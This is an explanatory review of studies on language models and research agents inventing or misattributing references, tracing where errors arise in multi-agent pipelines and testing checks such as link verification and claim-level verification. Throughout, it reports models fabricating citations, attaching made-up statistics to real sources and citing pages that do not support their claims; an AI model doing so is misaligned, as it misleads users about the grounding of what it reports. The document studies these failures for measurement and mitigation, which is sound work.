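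*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results from models that definitely had search turned off. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. A program searched for each suggested paper's title in four indexes, including PubMed and Google Scholar, and the researchers reviewed close matches by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if no index listed its title.

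Of more than 24,000 responses, 55.4% gave a fabricated reference. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Across all models, it ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference 52.1% of the time, so 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, had a rate of 13.0%. The test included some reasoning models, but Topaz and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so their results don't show whether longer reasoning helps.

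The two studies used different models, but the tasks probably explain much of the gap. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite, and may stick to famous ones. Topaz and colleagues asked models for a reference to fit a particular passage, including the reference's authors, journal, year and identifying number. Of their 69 passages, 50 came from published papers whose original reference was fabricated, so some may have no real paper that fits. Declining would then be a good answer, but most of the models almost never declined. The low rates that Queen and Zou found may therefore not apply when a user asks for a source for one specific, obscure claim.

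A reference to a real paper can still be partly invented. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title and identifying number led to the same real paper. Among these references, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7%. The models typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. This resembles GPT-4o's biographies, where the model had to keep adding details after its reliable knowledge ran out. The models could have avoided many of these errors by writing less, since the researchers accepted a correct first author followed by "et al."

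Models that invent papers at similar rates can differ greatly in how often they name the authors correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gave verifiable references about 77% of the time, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in only 28.7%. A test that checks only whether the title exists would rate the two models as nearly equal.

### References from models that can search

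Early tests of web-enabled models were disappointing, even though search should prevent most of these errors by letting a model copy a paper's details instead of recalling them. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day about a study of economics topics, reports that in April 2025 at least a third of the references from GPT-4o with web search were not real. The prompts asked for published papers, but the model also cited websites such as Investopedia.

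In *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026) asked three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini for references on 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, repeating the requests on three days. They checked all 1,947 references, distinguishing invented papers from smaller mistakes. The two versions with web search did best, but only 51% of the references from ChatGPT-4.1 with search and 41% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro with search were accurate.

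The remaining 49% of ChatGPT-4.1's references were faulty. Wholly false references made up between 1% and 22% of the total across the three ChatGPT versions and three days, so more than half of this version's faulty references must have had a smaller mistake, such as a missing detail, a wrong author or a wrong identifying number. Some of the wrong authors seemed to come from other papers listed on the same web page, so searching can introduce this kind of error as well as prevent it. A wrong last digit in an identifying number is also serious, because it leads the reader to a different paper.

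Newer models seem to do better. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave few faulty references when they could search. The questions and methods differ too much from those of the economics and medicine tests for an exact comparison, but an improvement would not be surprising, since those tests used models from 2024 and early 2025.

Such delays are common. In the 1,845 comparative studies of language models covered by *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), the median model was 474 days old when the study appeared online. Queen and Zou found that most of the findings they tested had weakened considerably or disappeared within 15 months (about 450 days) of publication. A published rate of invented references is therefore often out of date by the time anyone reads it.

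How a system uses its search results may matter more than whether it can search. Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, compared general chatbots with academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. In a test of 100 references, and in earlier studies, the academic tools almost never invented a paper. They retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code rather than the language model, so the model has little opportunity to make up a title, however many papers it cites. The tools still pass on small mistakes from their indexes, and they sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, as GPT-5.2 often did on HalluHard's research questions.

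### Invented references in published papers

Invented references have become more common in scientific papers even as the best models have improved. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an earlier analysis, led by Topaz, in which the share of biomedical papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026. In one paper about urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

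These counts depend on how many researchers use language models and on how often the models invent references. If ten times as many writers asked for references and the models invented half as many per request, the number of fabricated references would still rise fivefold. Some writers also use older or smaller models, which fabricate far more than the best ones, and some check the references before they submit a paper.

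A larger audit of 111 million references in scientific papers estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. It cannot isolate the effect of search or reflection, because a published reference list does not show which model produced an entry, whether that model could search, or whether it reviewed its draft.

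## Where errors enter a multi-step research run

A finished research report doesn't show which step produced a mistake. A deep research agent passes information through several language models, or several calls to one model, and any of these steps can change a fact or lose its source. If errors accumulate with every step, long runs will be unreliable even when their sources are good. But if most errors arise where a model combines several sources, developers can concentrate on those steps.

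### How a research agent divides the work

OpenAI and Google disclose little about how their agents work, so the most detailed evidence comes from open systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the top three open systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks.

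Each system consists of several agents, which are language models with their own instructions and inputs. A searcher fetches web pages and shortens them to summaries or word-for-word snippets. Researchers turn this material into notes with citations. An orchestrator assigns the work and produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner that drafts the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters for the orchestrator to edit.

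Suppose a user asks for a history of the Halvorsen Bridge. The planner lists the opening date as something to find. The searcher finds the county archive's page and shortens it to a sentence saying the bridge opened in 1937. A researcher combines this sentence with material from a tourist page into a note and links it to the archive. The orchestrator, which may never see the archive page, rewrites the note as part of a paragraph. For the final paragraph to be correct, the year and the link must both remain accurate through three rewrites.

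In one AI-Q run, an unsupported claim about the US Space Force first appeared in the searcher's summary. The searcher wrote that a new office would share tracking data with NASA and feed it into joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned this. The researcher repeated the part about databases and attached the addresses of two real articles. The orchestrator passed this on as plans to put the data into shared databases and cited three real articles, none of which supported the claim.

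Rewriting can also make fabricated details harder to spot. In another run, a researcher made up commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service. The orchestrator replaced them with a vague remark about scheduled limits but kept the link to Google's real documentation.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

To find where such errors start, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output only with the text that agent had received. An agent that faithfully repeats an invented claim passes this test, and the agent that invented it fails. They sorted the failures into four types, which the bridge can illustrate:

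- **Hallucination:** the orchestrator writes that the bridge opened in June 1937, but nothing it received mentions June.
- **Uncited input reliance:** a researcher's note does mention June, but gives no source for it.
- **Uncited output:** the note links 1937 to the archive, but the orchestrator leaves out the link.
- **Insufficient citations:** a sentence gives the opening year and the length of the bridge, which come from two pages, and cites only one.

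A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks for these errors in this order and stops at the first one it finds. An invented sentence with no citation therefore counts only as a hallucination. A sentence with that label can still be true. In one case, an orchestrator added details that weren't in the text it had received, but some of them did appear on the page it cited, so it had probably learned those in training.

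Two graduate students labelled each of 50 AI-Q sentences to check the automatic labelling, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic label matched theirs exactly in 76% of cases. That is too imprecise to rank agents a few points apart, but most gaps in the results are far larger.

The researchers sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 tasks. The table gives the share of those sentences, or of snippets, that contained a mistake.

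| System | Agent and its material | Model | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets from one page | search service | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summary of several pages | search service | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets from one page | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
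| MS-Agent | Searcher, summary of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summary of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of cases. AI-Q's summaries of several pages had mistakes in 62.0% of cases, but they are being compared with snippets of copied text, which leave less room for error than summaries do.

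The other two systems allow better comparisons. In MS-Agent, the smallest model wrote the one-page summaries and made almost no mistakes. The researcher ran on a larger model and made mistakes in nearly half its sentences, and 92% of those mistakes were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit uses the same model throughout, so a difference between models can't explain why its error rate rose from 14.9% to 50.0% and then to 92.5% as the material came from more sources.

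The strength of the model seems to affect the type of error. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher but only 31% of those by its orchestrator, which runs on a much stronger model. None of the sampled mistakes by MS-Agent's orchestrator were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, hallucinations dominated at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues point out that they only observed this pattern. Testing it would require running one system with the same model in every role.

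### Errors that reach the final report

Many of these mistakes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator uses only some of the notes. So the researchers also started from the final reports and measured citation recall, which is the percentage of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources they cite. It was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. For each sentence that failed, they first checked whether the orchestrator had made an error of its own. If it hadn't, they checked the agent that had supplied the passage, and kept working backward until they found an agent that had made an error.

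In AI-Q, 84.7% of errors arose at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher. About 31% of all its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% of errors arose at the orchestrator and 47.4% at the reporter, and only about 11% were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, all errors arose at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit often attributed a made-up, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

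Citation recall alone can be misleading. If the traced errors are typical of all the failures, hallucinations affected about 13% of the sentences that needed a source in AI-Q's reports, 8% in MS-Agent's and 88% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent had half of AI-Q's citation recall but probably fewer hallucinations. It sometimes cited its own internal notes, which a reader can't open. *DREAM* (2026) found a similar mismatch between citation quality and factuality in other open agents. Smolagents Open Deep Research scored only 4.8 for citation integrity, mainly because it rarely linked claims to sources, but its factuality score of 58.2 was the highest of the three agents tested.

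About 56% of the sampled sentences from AI-Q's researcher were hallucinations, but the study traces failures to the researcher in only about 6% of the final sentences that needed a source. Some of the researcher's errors probably don't reach the final answer, because the orchestrator selects from the notes and also receives the original snippets. The tracing method also explains part of the gap. If the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the study attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator did something wrong, and earlier steps may also have gone wrong in some of them.

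### Two changes to the orchestrator's inputs and instructions

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately on 50 tasks. The first change replaced the researchers' notes to the orchestrator with only the snippets from the pages those notes cited. The second told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Citation precision in the table is the share of citations that are appropriate.

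| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and precision by 3 to 7 points, with no noticeable loss in report quality. The recall figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so that gain could be partly due to chance. The precision gain from using snippets is somewhat more certain.

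The instruction worked mainly by making the orchestrator add citations. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but citation mistakes overall fell only from 70% to 60%. The combined share of uncited input reliance and insufficient citations must therefore have risen from about 22% to 47%. Many sentences probably gained a link that supported only part of their content. The researcher's share of errors also rose, from 14.8% to 23.0%, which would be expected if the orchestrator's mistakes had been hiding earlier ones.

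### Research agents compared with the models inside them

Researchers can't trace errors through commercial agents in this way, but they can compare an agent with a simpler system that uses the same model. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 tasks based on published survey papers. A language model read each survey and wrote a request that the survey would answer, with a cut-off date and an instruction not to cite the survey. In July 2025, the researchers ran the tasks on two commercial agents and on four models that had search tools and could make at most five tool calls.

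They used GPT-4o to find the passage in each cited page that best matched the statement and to judge whether the two agreed. The last column below is calculated from the previous two.

| System | References per report | Cited statements per report | Statements that match their source | Statements that don't, per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 88.2 | 78.9% | 18.6 |
| o3 with search | 12.3 | 16.2 | 31.4% | 11.1 |
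| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 96.2 | 72.9% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.3 | 6.6 | 59.2% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 5.5 | 12.1 | 44.9% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 6.7 | 14.9 | 73.7% | 3.9 |

OpenAI's agent ran on o3, but its statements matched their sources more than twice as often as those of o3 with search. Statements from Google's agent also matched their sources more often than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Taking more steps therefore doesn't necessarily make citations less accurate, although Li and colleagues suspect that the agents also have extra training or a separate writing stage. Both agents' reports still contained more unsupported statements, because they contained many more statements overall.

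OpenAI's and Google's agents each found under 4% of the sources that human experts had cited in the original surveys. But those surveys cited 153 works on average, so a report with ten references could cover at most about 7%. Of the references that OpenAI's agent gave, 38.5% were also in the original survey's list, compared with 14.5% for Google's.

Two Gemini models searched the web and voted on the statements without a citation, and judged a surprisingly high 95.8% of those from OpenAI's agent to be correct. This doesn't mean that uncited statements are more reliable, because any source on the web could support them, whereas a cited statement had to agree with the page it cited.

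Li and colleagues found both invented sources and misused real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that counts bus passengers from video and cited a paper on the website ResearchGate, but the link's address did not exist. OpenAI's agent credited "Kulkarni et al. (2025)" with a method for training models to write database queries. The linked paper did describe such a method, but Kulkarni was not one of its authors. Kulkarni had written a different paper on the subject, which the agent's report didn't cite, so the agent may have mixed up a source it had read with one it remembered.

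### Citation quality in commercial agents

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) ran 303 questions through public search and research products in August 2025. It checked every statement against every source the answer listed, so it could distinguish claims with the wrong link from claims that no listed source supported. GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31.4% in ordinary search and 79.1% in deep research, and its share of relevant statements without support fell from 58.9% to 12.5%. For You.com and Perplexity, the unsupported share rose from between 23% and 47% in ordinary search to 74.6% and 97.5%, respectively, in deep research.

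These figures deserve some caution. The automatic judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Four of the eight measures for GPT-5's agent are exactly 87.5% or 12.5%, which is very unlikely to happen by chance across 303 questions. The paper also gives two values for the citation accuracy of Google's agent, 50.3% in a table and 40.3% in the text.

Perplexity's own benchmark, *DRACO* (2026), again suggests that the system around a model matters. It has 100 tasks based on requests from Perplexity's users, and experts wrote about 39 grading criteria for each. Fewer than five per task concern citations, mostly whether the report cites primary sources. On the citation criteria, Claude Opus 4.5 with search scored 42.1%, the lowest result, while Perplexity's agent scored 62.5% using the same model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the model with search scored 56.2% and the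 agent scored 64.6%, the highest result.

Perplexity designed *DRACO* and came first in it, so the test may favour the company's own methods, although Perplexity drew the tasks from requests that had left its users dissatisfied. *DRACO* grades only finished reports, so its results don't show whether planning, searching or writing produced the improvement.

### How often one mistake leads to another

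If each hand-off independently spoiled a share e of the claims passing through it, the share still sound after n hand-offs would be:

(1 − e)ⁿ

Errors can accumulate over many steps only if later steps build on earlier ones. With a 5% error rate per hand-off, 86% of claims would survive three hand-offs and 8% would survive 50. But a claim seldom passes through 50 hand-offs in a run with 50 searches. In AI-Q, it goes from searcher to researcher to orchestrator, however many other searches the run includes.

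In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) graded whole research runs instead of final reports. They reconstructed the visible plans, searches and summaries of six agents on 100 tasks chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. A quarter of the tasks had no answer.

In these runs, 10% to 15% of claims were fabricated, and another 7% to 21% cited a document that didn't support them. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions built on an earlier hallucination. That is little evidence that errors spread from step to step, but Zhan and colleagues still name propagation as one of the main causes of failure. A single search based on a false premise can misdirect much of a run. The propagation measure also covers only actions, so it wouldn't count a false claim that later agents copied, as with the Space Force office.

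The agents also overlooked useful evidence they had found. Zhan and colleagues grouped the retrieved passages by content, ranked the groups by relevance to the question, and gave each ignored group a penalty:

penalty = size of the group × number of lower-ranked groups used ÷ rank

A score of 1 means the worst possible choice of groups. The score rises most when an agent ignores a large group at the top of the ranking while using many less relevant ones. Scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok. Leaving out relevant groups can make a report incomplete even when every sentence in it is accurate.

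Errors can carry over from one step to the next in a conversation, where some of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappear in later ones. In the research conversations that Fan and colleagues ran for HalluHard, DeepSeek-Reasoner repeated the smallest share of its wrong references (3.7%, or 16 of 433) and GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest (20.5%, or 34 of 166). None of the models in this count could search.

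Hallucination rates rose over the course of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, but most wrong references didn't reappear in later turns, and follow-up questions may also ask for more obscure details. In programming, the rates fell, even though earlier mistakes remained in the context. Those conversations tended to move from a broad request to a specific problem, such as fixing one function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

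### Longer runs and the amount of material to combine

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of run length most directly, in *Cited but Not Verified*. They gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 limits of between 2 and 150 tool calls and checked the citations in the resulting reports. With a limit of 2, about 80% of the cited statements agreed with their sources for both models. With a limit of 150, only 17% agreed for GPT-5.4 and 58% for Opus 4.6. Yet at every limit, more than 92% of the links worked, and more than 92% of the cited pages were on the right topic.

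The size of the drop may depend partly on how the researchers matched claims to sources. If a passage ended with a citation, they applied that citation to all the uncited sentences before it. A model that wrote longer passages after more searching would fail more often, even if it used its sources just as carefully. The automatic judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

Still, the pattern suggests that the models kept finding suitable pages but got worse at reporting what those pages said. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to write from too many passages at once. This doesn't conflict with GPT-5 mini's gains from more searching on BrowseComp-Plus, because it needed to find only one answer there, while a model writing a report also has to summarise and cite each additional page correctly.

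Overall, the evidence suggests that errors enter mainly when a model merges sources, and that the number of steps matters less. Longer runs seem to add errors mostly because they give the model more to combine, though the commercial agents in *ReportBench* show that good design or training can offset this. A stronger model also helps, since AI-Q's orchestrator combined more material than its researcher but made fewer than half as many mistakes. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes from AI-Q's researchers with snippets, its citations became more precise. AI-Q could search as much as before, but its orchestrator no longer relied on another model's merged summary.

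## Whether checking against outside evidence removes the errors

Even with snippets in place of notes, about three in ten claims in AI-Q's reports that needed a source lacked proper support. A developer can also have the model check its draft and correct whatever fails. Rereading alone seldom exposes a false claim about the world, because the draft contains nothing to compare the claim with. A web page or database provides that comparison, but a check finds only the errors it looks for. For example, testing whether a link works won't reveal that the page contradicts the claim.

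### Searching after the draft

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced a form of self-critique that uses tools. For factual questions, the model writes an answer, searches Google to test it, writes a critique based on the results and revises the answer, for up to three rounds. The table shows the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each set. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that accepts several answers to ambiguous questions.

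| | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Critique without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Critique with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Search while answering, no critique | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |

Most of the gain came from search. On HotpotQA, the model did almost as well when it searched while answering and skipped the critique, but on the other two datasets, it did much better when it answered first and searched afterwards.

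Even with outside evidence, the model changed some correct answers to wrong ones. When Gou and colleagues let it revise only its wrong answers, its score on AmbigNQ rose to 69.6%. The ordinary procedure, in which it could revise any answer, therefore corrected about 18 answers in every hundred and made about 8 correct ones wrong.

### Testing whether links work

Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests web addresses and had them answer 435 of the ExpertQA questions. As in the earlier study, the program uses the Wayback Machine to tell dead pages from addresses that are probably invented. It reports an address as unknown if it gets any response other than a working or missing page, such as a block on automated visitors.

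Suppose a model writes that the Halvorsen Bridge opened in 1937 and cites a page on the county archive's website, using an address it pieced together from memory. A link-checking program finds neither the page nor an archived copy, and reports that the address was probably invented. The model searches again, finds the archive's real page and replaces the link. It then runs the program on the new link, which is reported as live, and the round of checking ends. If the model had found no suitable page, it could have removed the link or the claim.

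The table shows the share of broken links before and after correction, the share the program could not classify, and the number of links per question in the earlier study and in this one.

| Model | Broken links | Unknown | Links per question | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% → 0.6% | 19.7% | 46.4 → 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% → 0.1% | 10.3% | 10.7 → 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% → 0.8% | 20.2% | 28.3 → 18.4 | 4.1 |

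The rates after correction are a little uncertain. In a separate breakdown of all the addresses the models proposed, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's, 0.7% of Gemini's and 0.5% of Claude's were classed as dead or probably invented. The models may have later replaced some of these addresses, though that wouldn't explain why Claude's figure is lower in the breakdown. By either measure, few known broken links remained.

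Some of the unknown links may also be dead. In the browser check of 600 such links from the earlier study, 11% were dead. If each model's unknown links were dead at that model's rate in the sample, the dead ones would add about 2 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude and 1.4 for Gemini. These figures may be too low, because 57% of the sampled links led only to a paywall or a page that blocked access, and an invented address on a working website might do the same.

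Part of GPT-5.1's improvement may come from citing fewer sources. A model that cites only its best sources can avoid many broken links without testing any of them. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart medicine, ChatGPT-5 invented no references in lists of up to ten references. In longer lists it invented ten references, all after the eleventh entry, although nine were on one broad, emerging topic.

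The earlier counts also came from the search tools' records rather than the answers. GPT-5.1 may therefore have cut its citations by much less than the table suggests, and some of the dead links in the "before" figures may never have been in its answers. Gemini's results are better evidence that testing helps, since its number of links hardly changed. A control group of models that cited pages in the same way without the program would have shown whether testing helps.

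GPT-5 nano, a weaker model, used the program to test its links but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were not live. A developer could prevent this by having ordinary code delete every flagged link, but the claims those links supported would then have no source.

### What a working link leaves unchecked

Even a perfect check that cited sources exist would miss claims that those sources don't support. On HalluHard's research questions, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims cited a real source that didn't support them, even with search.

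Correcting links may also encourage models to cite sources after the fact, because a model replacing a broken link has already written the claim and is looking for a page to cite. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research by Wallat and colleagues in which, for up to 57% of citations from search-based systems, the model had answered from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. This does little harm if the document supports the claim, but a link check will also accept a document that only covers the same topic.

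### Checking each part of a question

Hard search questions often contain many conditions, and a wrong answer may meet most of them. *FineVerify* uses this structure to choose between several attempts at the same question:

1. The model splits the question into smaller ones, each testing one condition.
2. It searches for an answer to the full question.
3. It searches for evidence on each condition and marks it as supported, not found or contradicted.
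4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, usually for up to four attempts, and stops early if an answer meets every condition.

The score of an answer is the share of conditions that the evidence supports:

score = supported conditions ÷ all conditions

If no answer meets every condition, the method returns the highest-scoring one. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about 13 conditions each, and those in the other three test sets have three or four.

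Such a check exposed an error in the benchmark's question about the 1980s animated film. The question originally included the condition that the 2023 article's author had received the AIA Henry Adams Medal. The benchmark's answer was *The Little Mermaid*, but the model found no evidence for the medal condition. The researchers then confirmed that the author and the medallist were different people with the same name, and reworded the question.

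The next table compares *FineVerify* with simpler ways of using four attempts. Accuracy is the average over all 564 questions in the four sets, and the cost is for GPT-5 mini.

| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% | $0.11 |
| Majority vote | 60.1% | 73.1% | $0.41 |
| Attempt with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% | $0.41 |
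| Model combines the four answers | 66.3% | 76.8% | $0.48 |
| One overall check of each answer | 64.7% | 75.2% | $0.59 |
| Check of each condition | 67.4% | 76.9% | $0.45 |

Most of the 8-point gain for GPT-5 mini came from making four attempts and choosing among them. Checking each condition added 1.6 points, or about nine questions, over choosing the answer by the model's stated confidence. For Gemini 3 Flash, checking each condition got one more question right than having the model combine its answers. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals for GPT-5 mini overlap on all four sets.

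The advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with four and 70.0% with 16, while the accuracy of a majority vote hardly improved. Many different wrong answers can look plausible on such questions, and the right one may appear only once among the attempts.

The check worked less well on the open web. When at least one of GPT-5 mini's four attempts was right, the method chose a right one 99.2% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, but only 89.0% and 80.3% of the time on two question sets that require live search. By calculation, all four attempts were wrong on about 39% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, so better checking could hardly have helped there.

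In those cases, the method still returns an answer. The researchers built it to raise accuracy and did not measure whether it could help a model decline to answer. A developer could return only answers that meet every condition, but a looser rule would return many wrong answers. In a small sample of wrong answers, the model marked 43% of the conditions as supported for GPT-5 mini and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of all the marks, so wrong answers do meet many of the conditions.

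### Models as reference checkers

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well models can spot faulty references. It has 2,526 bibliography entries, of which 1,036 are genuine. The others describe papers that don't exist or give real papers the wrong title, authors, venue or identifying number. The task covers only these details, not whether a paper supports a claim.

Twelve of the models had to judge the entries from memory. In separate tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could make up to five lookups per entry. The researchers also tested their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, which compares entries with databases. They then combined the program with a model, which received only the entries the program could not settle.

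A checker that flags genuine references creates work for whoever reviews the flags. How much depends on p, the share of references that are faulty. If the checker catches a share d of the faulty entries and wrongly flags a share a of the genuine ones, then:

share of flags that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × a)

Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic value of p for papers submitted to a conference. AI systems can have far higher rates. In Shi and colleagues' *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, six medical research systems hallucinated between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references. The last two columns below apply the formula to 2% and 36.8%.

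| Checker | Faulty entries caught | Genuine entries flagged | Right flags, at 2% | Right flags, at 36.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% | 54% |
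| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with lookups | 99.0% | 43.1% | 4% | 57% |
| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 94% |

Sonnet 4.6 is therefore fairly useful for checking a draft full of invented references, but nine out of ten of its flags on submitted papers would be false alarms.

Lookups helped the models catch more faulty entries, but Sonnet 4.6 also flagged far more genuine ones. The models tended to flag an entry as soon as one database had no match for it, even though no database is complete. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging an entry only if several databases lack it or if its details conflict with a record. Their combined system largely avoids the problem because it gives the model only the doubtful entries. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

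Treating missing evidence as a failure did help in *FineVerify*. When the researchers gave "not found" the same credit as "supported", GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, which wiped out almost all of the method's gain. But that method only compares candidates, so a gap in the documents lowers every candidate's score on the same condition and may not change which one wins. A reference checker, however, judges each entry alone, so a gap in the database can make it wrongly flag a genuine paper.

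Models that relied on memory often mistook recent papers for hallucinated ones. Kim and colleagues gave them 300 genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, some of which had appeared after the models' training data ended. Eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of these papers as hallucinated. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 12.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3%, about the same as for older papers.

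Those two models had some of the most recent training data, so they may have remembered the papers. They may also be better at recognising that an unfamiliar paper can be real. A separate test of whether Opus 4.7 could name the papers' authors supported the second explanation, but the researchers consider the evidence preliminary.

The results can also change while the model's name stays the same. Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of older genuine papers in May 2026 and 15.4% in September 2026. A journal or developer that relies on a hosted model would need to keep retesting it.

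Most of the faulty entries are artificial, and real ones may be harder to spot. Rao and colleagues cite a similar benchmark, CiteAudit, on which a group of cooperating models was 97% accurate with generated references but 90% with real-world ones.

### Checking what the source says

To check whether a source supports a claim, a system has to find the source, read the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Rao and colleagues summarise several systems that do this. SemanticCite reads the full text and sorts citations into supported, partly supported, unsupported and uncertain, with an accuracy of 84%. BibAgent, from January 2026, was almost perfectly accurate on papers it could open, but 66% to 80% accurate when the cited paper was behind a paywall. The tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

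A fairly accurate checker would remove many errors. Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, 30 of them unsupported, which is roughly the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search on HalluHard's research questions. Suppose also that the checker is right about 88% of the supported claims and 88% of the unsupported ones, about as often as HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators. If the model deletes every claim that fails the check, it removes about 26 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones. About 4 of the remaining 66 claims, or 6%, are unsupported.

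Rewriting claims until they pass would weaken the check, because each new version of an unsupported claim is another chance for the checker to pass it wrongly. If the checker wrongly passed 12% of unsupported claims, independently each time, about 32% would pass within three attempts. The model might also fix some claims while rewriting them, so the actual figure would lie somewhere between 12% and 32%.

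Medical studies from 2026 have made more progress on checking reference details than on checking whether references support the claims. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a test by Shin, Lee and colleagues, in which three models with web search wrote 270 reviews on heart medicine. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Only 0.6% of the faulty references were entirely invented, while 77% had a valid PubMed number that led to a different article.

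These errors are wrong numbers in the references, and the intended paper may well support the claim, although Yesil Science describes them as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. Most of these references would pass a link test, because the number leads to a working page.

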